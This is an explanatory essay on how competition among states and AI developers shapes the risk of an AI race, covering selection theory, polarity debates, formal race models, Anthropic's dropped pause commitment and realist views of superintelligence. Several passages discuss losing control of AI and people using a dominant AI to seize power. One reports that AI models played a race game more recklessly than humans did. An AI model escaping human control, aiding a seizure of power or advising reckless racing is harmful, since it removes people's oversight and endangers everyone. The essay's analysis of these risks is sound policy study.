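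This kind of selection can work without any firm going bankrupt, so it is a better analogy for world politics than houseflies are. It is also worrying for AI, because the developers that took the largest risks might end up with the most influence over the technology, whatever happens to the average developer. But aggression is only one way for states to gain influence, as Rendall accepts. China has become a great power since 1979 mostly through trade and industry, and has fought no major war in that time.

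He also gives a reason to doubt that competition forces everybody to behave alike. Worker-run firms tend to care more about preserving jobs, and they respond to market changes in ways that do not maximise profit. If selection were strict, they should disappear. They are rare, but apparently because few are started, not because they fail more often, and many last for decades. The economist Gregory Dow suggests that they survive because they are more productive in other ways. Workers who share in the earnings have a reason to work hard and to make sure their colleagues do too. Similarly, Rendall argues that Western democracies could compete less hard than the Soviet Union in the Cold War because they had more resources.

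In the selection model, a careful developer that loses 20 per cent of its relative growth by testing for longer can still survive if its caution makes up the loss by attracting better researchers or more loyal customers.

### Large scales and small ones

Selection might therefore leave individual actors much freedom and still shape the system as a whole. Dafoe proposed a theory of this kind in 2015, in a defence of technological determinism, the view that technology develops partly by its own logic and shapes society. Most scholars use the term as a criticism, and they can point to many cases in which inventors, customers and governments chose one design over another, apparently for social reasons. Dafoe thought that each view could be right under different conditions, the most important being the scale of analysis.

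He called his theory "military-economic adaptationism". People may accept or refuse a technology as they like over a few years or within a single village, but over centuries, economic and military competition among many rival societies narrows the range of arrangements that can last. The theory explains how technology can seem to have a direction without having a will of its own.

Japan's rulers, for example, had a choice about guns for as long as no strong rival was near. Japanese armies used large numbers of guns in the late sixteenth century, but gunmaking then declined for more than two hundred years under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept the country at peace and largely closed to foreigners. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had built a modern army.

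Under this theory, a school could still ban chatbots and a company could still decide how its chatbot talks. The theory predicts much less variety in how rival great powers use AI for war, if some uses give a clear advantage. It is hard to apply between these cases, because it is unclear at what scale actors stop having a choice. If a critic finds a society that refused a useful technology, a defender of the theory might reply that the area was too small or the time too short. Dafoe also treated his theory as a special case of a more general one, "sociotechnical selectionism", which can also cover theories of social choice. A theory that broad can fit almost any history, so useful predictions have to come from its narrower versions.

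### Two centuries of railways and telephones

One such prediction is that countries should adopt new technology faster when competition among states is more intense. Milner and Solstad tested it in *Technological Change and the International System*, using data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how much the use of each technology per person grew each year in each country. They stopped counting a technology once it became outdated, so that a country which sent fewer telegrams after it got telephones would not appear to be in technological decline.

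Milner and Solstad studied the adoption of technology because most countries get nearly all their new technology from abroad. They argue that a threatening world gives governments a reason to override the established industries and other vested interests at home that often resist adoption.

Their measure of competition is how evenly states share power. Each state's share, *s*, is its average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. With *n* states, concentration is

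√[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

Concentration is 0 if all states are equally strong and 1 if one state has everything. In a world of four states with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, Σ*s*² is 0.52 and concentration is √(0.27/0.75), or 0.6. The real figure stayed between 0.22 and 0.42 over the period.

Technology adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. In the main statistical model, a fall of 0.01 in concentration is associated with about 0.34 percentage points more growth per year. A fall of one standard deviation from the average, from 0.28 to 0.24, raises expected growth by nearly a third, from 4.26 to about 5.6 per cent a year. At that rate, use of a technology would double in less than 13 years instead of more than 16. This difference was larger than those associated with civil war, war between states, or a comparable change in a country's level of democracy.

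When Milner and Solstad averaged all countries and technologies into a single figure for each year, concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation. For particular technologies in particular countries, concentration and several other factors together accounted for only about 9 per cent. This difference is consistent with Dafoe's argument, but some of it would appear even if he were wrong, because averaging removes local accidents.

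Milner and Solstad tested whether changes in the concentration of power came before changes in technology adoption. Past concentration helped to predict later adoption even after they took past adoption into account, but past adoption did not help to predict later concentration. When they also dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign enemy, the relationship became about 20 per cent stronger, as one would expect if fear of other states was driving adoption.

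Sweden's railways show the process in more detail. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts had failed. Then the Crimean War broke out between Russia and an alliance that included Britain and France. It was already well known that railways could move troops, but the war made defence urgent. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and the government soon took charge of building the main lines. By the early 1870s, it was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on railways.

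Sweden's government acted in anticipation, influenced partly by examples abroad. Nobody had attacked Sweden, and most of the war was fought more than a thousand miles away. Similarly, the governments in Milner and Solstad's mathematical model support new technology because they expect to face challenges later. The study is therefore good evidence that competition changes states' behaviour, but not that it eliminates states.

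The study is also limited because every country faces the same concentration of power in any given year. It has more than 80,000 observations of technology but only one value of concentration per year, and the years are not independent of one another. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that prediction does not prove causation, and that measures of power overlap with measures of technology. For example, steel and energy make a country strong and also go into its railways. The results held when they left steel and energy out.

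The study also concerns the spread of existing technology, so it doesn't forecast the course of a race to build the most capable AI, which is largely about invention. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and how quickly the twenty technologies they studied were invented. They warn that their theory may apply less well to cutting-edge technology that leading states can keep from others, such as machines for making computer chips. They also measured how fast countries adopted technology, not how safely. Fast adoption brought enormous benefits, and a government that builds railways quickly doesn't necessarily build them badly.

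### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Competition between AI developers is a more recent example. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model became able to do certain dangerous things, such as help people make biological weapons. If the company could not introduce them in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

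On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this with a version that separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards but turned its toughest security standard, meant to stop states from stealing its models, into a recommendation. It also dropped the implied promise to pause whenever it could not keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while its rivals continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. This is very close to the selection model, in which careful developers keep their habits and lose their share. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

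By its own account, Anthropic had not paused and fallen behind, and it did not point to another careful developer that had. It therefore seems to have made the decision in anticipation of elimination rather than in response to it.

Socialization among AI developers has worked in the opposite direction, spreading caution through imitation, at least on paper. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have adopted such policies.

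A subtler form of selection may still have played a part. Companies that refuse to build frontier models have no influence over how frontier developers behave, so the people who face this decision are mostly people who have already chosen to compete. Rendall argues that great powers need not consciously seek influence, because their sincere beliefs often lead them to act as if they did. Anthropic's belief that it must stay near the front to make AI safer leads it to act this way, whether or not the belief is true.

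Besides competition, Anthropic cited Washington's lack of interest in regulating AI as a reason for the change, and said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. It had also found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. These problems would have made the old policy difficult to follow even without rivals.

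Anthropic had three options, according to Williams and Freund. It could have kept the promise and paused if necessary. It could have kept the promise and relied on an escape clause, which since 2024 had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks, as it did. Williams and Freund prefer the last option, partly because a company that has to pause when a model crosses a threshold has a reason not to admit that it has crossed. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever really pause. But they think it could have made more binding promises that didn't depend on what its rivals did, such as a minimum level of spending on safety.

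The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think such promises from AI developers are worthless. A company that wants to keep building also has an interest in describing its decision as forced, so its own explanation is not the best evidence that it was.

The new policy keeps some promises to wait. Anthropic says that if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If there is strong evidence that every competitor close behind or ahead has contained the risk, it will also delay, if necessary, to match their standard. Here Anthropic behaves rather like a hunter who will stay at his post if the others do. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals,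 when race pressure is greatest, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Williams and Freund fear that some other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If most developers keep their promises under the same competition, Anthropic's decision will look more like a choice. If most drop them, the decision will be harder to interpret, because they may have felt the same pressure or simply copied Anthropic.

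## How the number of rivals affects stability

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only if it has no close rival, or if every close rival is careful. Each additional competitor makes both conditions harder to meet. Scholars of international politics have argued since the 1960s about whether the world is safer with two great powers or with several. They call the number of great powers the system's polarity, and a system with only one is unipolar.

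Scholars have also disagreed about what "stable" means. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), Waltz used the word to cover both how long a system lasts and how peacefully it adjusts. According to Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*, Waltz later dropped peace from the definition and called his earlier usage a mistake. Multipolar Europe was very stable in the later sense, since the system lasted three centuries, but its states fought many wars. The dispute described here is mainly about peace.

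### Two powers or many?

Waltz thought two great powers were safer than several, partly because each knew the other was its main threat. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, could treat Czechoslovakia as a faraway country about which the British knew nothing. Waltz observed that President Truman could not say this about Korea in 1950, because any gain for one superpower looked like a loss for the other, and neither could rely on another country to respond.

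Two dominant powers can also restrain their allies. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because if Austria-Hungary had collapsed, Germany would have stood alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal without first getting the United States' agreement. The United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because it did not depend on either ally for its own safety.

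Waltz admitted that two powers tend to overreact to each other. With several powers, the typical error is miscalculation, as when Hitler hoped that his opponents would not unite. Waltz thought miscalculation was worse because it can lead to a war among the great powers, while overreaction at worst wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. The wars in Korea and Vietnam were limited for the superpowers, but they killed millions of people.

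Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, took the opposite view. (Singer also wrote about levels of analysis.) They expected wars to become less frequent and less intense as a system moved away from bipolarity. With more powers, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another, so hostility is less likely to become entrenched. Each government also has to divide its attention among more powers, leaving less for an arms race with any one rival.

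A system of *n* powers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each power can give each rival an average of 1/(*n* − 1) of its attention. Two powers form a single pair and can watch each other all the time. With five powers there are ten pairs, and each power can give each rival only a quarter of its attention on average.

A power with more rivals can give less attention to each. Whether this makes war less likely depends on how quickly the risk between two powers falls as their attention to each other falls. Suppose the risk of war is 1 when there are only two powers. Five powers form 10 pairs, and if each power divides its attention equally, each rival gets a quarter of it. If a pair's risk is proportional to the attention they give each other, the total risk is 10 × ¼ = 2.5. But a quarrel may need both sides to escalate it. If the risk is proportional to one side's attention multiplied by the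 other's, the total is 10 × ¼ × ¼, or about 0.63.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total risk, proportional to attention | Total risk, proportional to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 4 | 0.57 |

Deutsch and Singer's conclusion therefore holds only if the danger falls faster than attention does and governments spread their attention fairly evenly. But a frightened government is likely to concentrate on one rival.

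Waltz thought divided attention was dangerous because a distracted government misjudges its rivals. He argued that uncertainty grows with the number of powers, because each must estimate the others' strength and guess which of them will side together. Three powers can divide into two camps in 3 ways, and five powers in 15. In the 1930s Britain had to divide its attention among Germany, Italy and Japan, and this did not prevent war with all three.

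Deutsch and Singer did not expect a multipolar system to last forever, because great powers tend to absorb or outlast one another. As an example, they cited the Italian city states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They also set aside the effect of any radical change in weapons.

### One power or three?

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States without an equal. Waltz expected other great powers to emerge soon and restore a balance. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance would be both durable and peaceful. He reasoned that no other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none would start one. The United States also had the means and the motive to calm quarrels among lesser powers. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that it might withdraw.

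Monteiro, writing in 2011, accepted that a world with one great power cannot have a war between great powers. But by his count, the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War ended. Those twenty-two years accounted for more than 25 per cent of the country's total time at war, though they made up less than 10 per cent of its history.

Monteiro's explanation depends on what the dominant state tries to do. If it defends the existing order or tries to improve its own position, it comes into conflict with states that resist, especially those too weak to deter it. If it withdraws, other states fight among themselves. This argument is a useful correction to Wohlforth, although years at war are a crude measure because they measure a short air campaign and a world war in the same units. Monteiro thought the period of American dominance was too short to test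 a structural theory. It also includes only one dominant state, so the effects of that state's position are hard to separate from the decisions of a few American presidents.

Systems with three great powers may be the least stable. Motin, in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, examines the few clear cases and finds them more prone to devastating great-power wars than systems with two great powers or many. One plausible reason is that any two of three equal powers can overwhelm the third, whereas two of five cannot overwhelm the other three. But Motin finds no modern example, and what held among ancient kingdoms may not hold among states with nuclear weapons.

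This result would be alarming if there are three great powers today, as Mearsheimer and many others believe, but the count is disputed. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* describes the emerging distribution of power as "unbalanced multipolarity", partly because middle powers have made large economic gains. It also questions whether multipolarity is more dangerous than bipolarity.

### What the statistics can show

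Waltz and his critics disagreed partly because "bipolar" was used to mean two different things. In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman separated the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. The Second World War, for example, had two camps but several great powers. Wayman measured power distribution and alliance patterns across the major powers from 1815 to 1965, at roughly five-year intervals, and found almost no correlation between them.

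He called power bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. Wars broke out about as often under bipolarity as under multipolarity, but three-quarters of the wars that began under multipolarity were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that began under bipolarity were small. This difference supports Waltz. The alliance patterns gave some support to Deutsch and Singer, because a shift away from two tight blocs was followed by less war in the twentieth century, though by more war in the nineteenth.

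Wayman's test is not quite a test of Waltz's theory. By Wayman's measure, power was bipolar for about two-thirds of the period, or roughly 100 years. Waltz thought bipolarity began only with the Second World War, so he would have counted most of those years as multipolar.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, by contrast, had counted clusters of allies among all states, calculated the number of pairs of clusters with Deutsch and Singer's formula, and found that more pairs went with more war. Wayman objected that in 1960 one of these clusters consisted of Finland and Mongolia. Adding it to the other ten raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. By Wayman's measure, alliances were more bipolar in the 1950s than at any time since the Napoleonic Wars, but by Bueno de Mesquita's, the 1950s were one of the four most multipolar decades.

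Better measures would help, but they would not provide more cases. Wayman had about thirty readings, and neighbouring readings are not independent because they include the same states and many of the same alliances. Waltz counted one bipolar period in modern history, and at least one of the two powers had nuclear weapons for nearly all of it. With only that case, no statistical method can separate the effect of polarity from the effect of nuclear weapons.

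### Racing to the precipice

Formal models avoid the shortage of cases, but they have to assume what the actors want. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c*, with every value from 0 to a maximum *μ* equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

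The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and that they all choose the same *s*. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things happen:

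- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

The teams will go on cutting safety for as long as the gain is greater than the cost. They stop when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

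*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams take every precaution and the chance is zero. Otherwise, the chance rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as *μ* rises, because skill then matters more and cutting corners helps a team less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with *μ* = 1, so a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping every precaution.

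| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

With an enmity of 0.5 and no information about capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 per cent. Information raises the chance in every case. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by gambling, and stronger teams have to cut safety to stay ahead of it. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety when the second-placed team is close behind.

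Adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. Suppose skill matters much more, with *μ* = 6, enmity is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster is then 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Deutsch and Singer's argument about attention does not apply to such a race. A state divides its attention because it fears particular neighbours, and an army guarding one border cannot guard another at the same time. A team in this model has to beat its best rival, whichever team that is, so each new team raises the score it expects to need.

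The model assumes a single finish line, but real developers release new AI systems every few months and can learn from one another's failures. Its teams also choose their level of safety once and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues recognised that agreements would complicate the result about information, because secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other.

### Recent models and experiments

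*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a longer race, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that threatens every lab.

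A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by more than a certain hurdle. With *N* labs the hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*Π*/(*Π* + *NB*)

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), *κ* is how strongly finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize (7.5 per cent a month), *Π* is the prize, and *B* is what every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe. Gan sets the prize at three times *B*. For two labs, the hurdle is 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 3/5, or 5 per cent. The hurdle rises with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

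| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 75 per cent figure for three labs is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the differences between rows are more informative than the levels themselves. The calculation also assumes that adding labs does not increase the total danger if speed stays the same. When Gan instead gave every lab a fixed danger of its own, some labs slowed down as others joined, but the total risk still rose with each added lab, from one to five.

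Gan's result about openness is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result about information, though the two seem to conflict. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. A lab that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but sharing discoveries removes what it would gain by hurrying. In practice, labs would fall short of this ideal by delaying publication or withholding some findings.

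A small number of rivals does not guarantee restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose products become dangerous once they advance beyond a safe level, which rises slowly. When neither firm is ahead, both pause if they are slightly above the safe level but race if they are far above it. Even very fast progress in safety does not rule out a race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave when given this sort of choice. Two players could develop safely, or take unsafe steps that paid more and moved them ahead faster but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players took more unsafe steps when they fell behind, which fits the suggestion that Uber gambled because it was trying to catch up. The result is less informative about catastrophe, since the setback hit only the player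 who had taken the risk.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game for two or more players. A safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5, so a company that is 2 behind needs four unsafe steps to catch up with a rival that stays safe. Leading AI models played the game with more extreme and less varied strategies than people did. If companies take advice from such models, several rivals might make the same reckless choice at once.

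### Are the poles states or developers?

Applying this to AI requires deciding which actors count as rivals. Among states, there are two for now, the United States and China, which Rendall and colleagues also take to be the likely racers. Russia has no developer near the frontier.

The number of rival AI developers depends on which ones are counted. The three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, form three pairs of rivals. Adding Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba makes eight developers and 28 pairs. Only states are poles in Waltz's sense, because companies are subject to governments. But models of AI races apply to whoever decides how fast to develop AI, and at present that is mostly the companies.

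The United States and China are far from equal in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use energy less efficiently. Comparing two sites does not give the ratio between the two countries, but it does suggest that there might be only one pole if poles were counted by computing power alone.

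Chinese models are only some months behind American ones. One reason is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than working out how to build the stronger model. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that, according to one American official, Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

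Distillation makes it easier to stay a close second than to take the lead, since a developer can copy only what someone else has already built. It works like open publication in Gan's model, except that it happens after a delay and without the leader's consent. If a lead lasts only a few months, winning is worth less and American developers have less reason to take risks for it. But a leader can respond by keeping its best models private, and a government that sees its lead disappearing may hurry.

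Two rivals were safer than several in Waltz's view partly because overreaction was the lesser evil. For AI that ranking may be wrong. An unnecessary missile wastes money and then sits in its silo. An unnecessary rush to build more capable AI could cause the disaster directly, even if the rival was never racing. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Two governments that watch only each other may be especially prone to this. (There is also some evidence on the other side, since Milner and Solstad found that countries adopt technology faster when power is spread more evenly.)

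### Should Western developers merge?

Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number. Some people have proposed merging the leading Western developers into one project under government control. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lone team has nobody to beat, so it has no reason to cut safety.

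*Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, examines the case for merging Western efforts to build AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is much less clear. Pooling chips and researchers might lengthen the Western lead and leave more time for safety, or China might see the merger as a threat and speed up. The effect on security is also uncertain, because one project is easier to guard than several but more tempting to spies.

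Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. With several developers, customers can go elsewhere, employees can leave for a rival, and outsiders can compare one company's claims with another's. If one project had far better AI than anybody else, the few people in charge of it might use it to escape the control of courts, voters and the rest of the government. Forethought leans against a merger and would rather improve whichever arrangement emerges than push for a single project.

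The models cover only accidents, so they cannot show whether merging rival projects would reduce the overall risk. Suppose that several competing projects have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic accident and, if they avoid one, a 2 per cent chance that somebody uses AI to seize power. The chance of escaping both is 0.8 × 0.98, or 78.4 per cent. A merged project with a 10 per cent chance of an accident does better only if its chance of leading to a seizure of power is below about 13 per cent, since 0.9 × 0.87 is also roughly 78 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but they show how a merger could halve the risk of an accident and still raise the overall risk if it made a seizure of power seven times as likely.

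The labs may be able to get much of the merger's safety while remaining separate companies. In Gan's model, a rule that sets one pace for all three labs lengthens the race from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 6. The rule has to bind all of them, because the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 per cent if one lab adopts the slower pace alone. The American government could impose such a rule on American developers, but it has no authority over Chinese ones.

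## Offensive and defensive realism on a race to superintelligence

Realists agree that under anarchy each state has to look after its own safety. They have long disagreed about how much power makes a state safe, so they also disagree about whether a state seeking safety would race to build superintelligence.

### How much power is enough?

Offensive realists think that great powers seek as much power as they can get. John Mearsheimer gave this theory its best-known form in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Defensive realists such as Jervis and Charles Glaser share Waltz's view that a sensible state seeks only enough power to be safe, since more would provoke its rivals. Glaser's article "Realists as Optimists" treats cooperation as a possible form of self-help.

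Like Waltz, Mearsheimer starts from anarchy. He adds that great powers can always do each other some harm, that none can be certain what the others intend, that survival is their main goal, and that they act rationally. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, observes that Waltz would find little fault with these assumptions; the two theories differ in their other premises.

| Question | Offensive realists | Defensive realists |
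|---|---|---|
| How much power makes a state safe? | Only dominance | A moderate amount |
| Can a government tell when it has enough? | No | Roughly |
| How do rivals respond to expansion? | Often slowly, each hoping another will act | By arming and allying against it |
| Does attacking pay? | Often | Seldom, if defence has the advantage |

According to Gowan in *A Calculus of Power*, Mearsheimer doubts that a state can tell when it has enough power, because no government can know what margin over its neighbours would be safe or predict how strong those neighbours will be in a decade or two.

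Suppose a state faces a 16 per cent chance of attack, and each new army it raises halves that chance. The first army removes 8 percentage points of risk, the second 4 and the third 2. A government that will pay for an army only if it removes at least 3 points stops after two. Waltz expects states to behave roughly like this. Mearsheimer thinks a state far ahead of its rivals has more reason to keep seeking power, because it can dominate its region and then have no neighbour to fear. Snyder concludes that Waltz and Mearsheimer differ mainly over how highly states value security. He finds this ironic because both theories are structural, yet how highly a state values security is a fact about the state, not the system.

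Mearsheimer tested his theory on six great powers. Japan, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union fit it well, but Snyder calls them "about as aggressive a collection of states as could be imagined". Yet even Germany was fairly peaceful between 1871 and 1900. Mearsheimer argues that it was waiting until it was strong enough to expand. Snyder objects that the same could be said of any peaceful state, which would make the theory impossible to refute. Likewise, if an American official assumes that Chinese restraint on AI is only patience, no amount of restraint could prove the official wrong.

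The National Interest's *The Best Defense* explains that defensive realists think all states could be safe at once, even under anarchy, if geography, technology or social organisation favours the defender. Their optimism would be hard to extend to superintelligence if no defence against it existed.

### A lead that might end anarchy

Mearsheimer did not expect any state to dominate the world. Oceans are hard for armies to cross, so a great power can usually hope to dominate only its own region, as the United States does. He concluded, in a line the magazine VQR quotes, that the world was "condemned to perpetual great-power competition". He allowed one unlikely exception, a state with such nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation.

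Superintelligence might create that exception. If it could find every hidden submarine and mobile missile, or build a perfect missile shield, the state that controlled it could disarm all the others. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2019 chapter by Maurizio Tinnirello for the idea that such a state could replace anarchy with hierarchy. An offensive realist would see this as one of the strongest possible reasons to race, because the winner would never have to compete again and the losers might never get another chance.

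The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, a principle Tinnirello discusses in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*. Offensive realism gives a reason to doubt that great powers would honour this principle. A government might sincerely accept it and still want to be the one that applies it.

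Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related case in June 2024 for the United States to race. He argued that a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment to make its AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seemed to assume China would not attack while it was losing, and would afterwards give in to pressure or prove easy to disarm. He also assumed that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety.

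Winning the race may not give a state dominance over its rivals. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If they are right, the winner would still face powerful rivals who could destroy it, and the offensive realist case for racing would be much weaker.

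### Deterrence by sabotage

A bid for supremacy would provoke rivals, and perhaps governments could use this fact to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a policy on this idea. The paper argues that, because there is no central authority above states, a government that expects a rival to gain superintelligence will fear for its survival, whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. It will therefore sabotage the rival's project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. Each government knows that the others would do this, so none makes an open bid for supremacy.

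"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. It rejects both a worldwide moratorium and an American attempt at a monopoly. It argues that attempting a monopoly would provoke the attack that the monopoly was meant to make impossible, which is close to the reasoning of defensive realism.

The main objection is that the threat may not be believable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would do enough damage, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

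Whether a threatened government should attack depends heavily on how likely it thinks its rival's project is to end in domination. Suppose, hypothetically, that it puts the chance at 10 per cent. Suppose also that bombing the data centres has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, which the government considers as bad as domination. If it does nothing, its risk of disaster is 10 per cent. If it attacks, the risk is 20 per cent from war plus 0.8 × 5 per cent from the surviving project, or 24 per cent, so it should do nothing. If it thought domination was 60 per cent likely, attacking would lower its risk from 60 per cent to 44 per cent.

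The break-even point is a one-in-three chance of domination. Until the threatened government thinks the chance is that high, its rival can keep building. Covert sabotage is easier to justify. With a 1 per cent risk of war and a one-in-five chance of success, it would be worth trying once the chance of domination passed about 5 per cent, but an attack so likely to fail might not deter a rival much.

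Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem, because a state knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack and can retaliate afterwards. To prevent superintelligence, a state has to act beforehand, on uncertain evidence about what someone else's computers are doing. Rendall and colleagues accept that a government might take the risk anyway, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

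### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the two main assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence and argue that these make a race self-defeating. One assumption is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. To do so, the state would have to gain power too fast for others to match and be able to defeat nuclear retaliation. The other is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival, as defensive realists suppose.

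If both assumptions hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

- China does not understand what superintelligence would mean.
- The project stays secret.
- China expects to win.

They answer that the United States would have no reason to race a China unaware of the stakes, that a project needing enormous data centres could not stay secret, and that China would have to be close behind to be confident of winning, leaving no time for safety. The last answer is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because a lead long enough to spend on safety is also long enough to frighten the rival into attacking.

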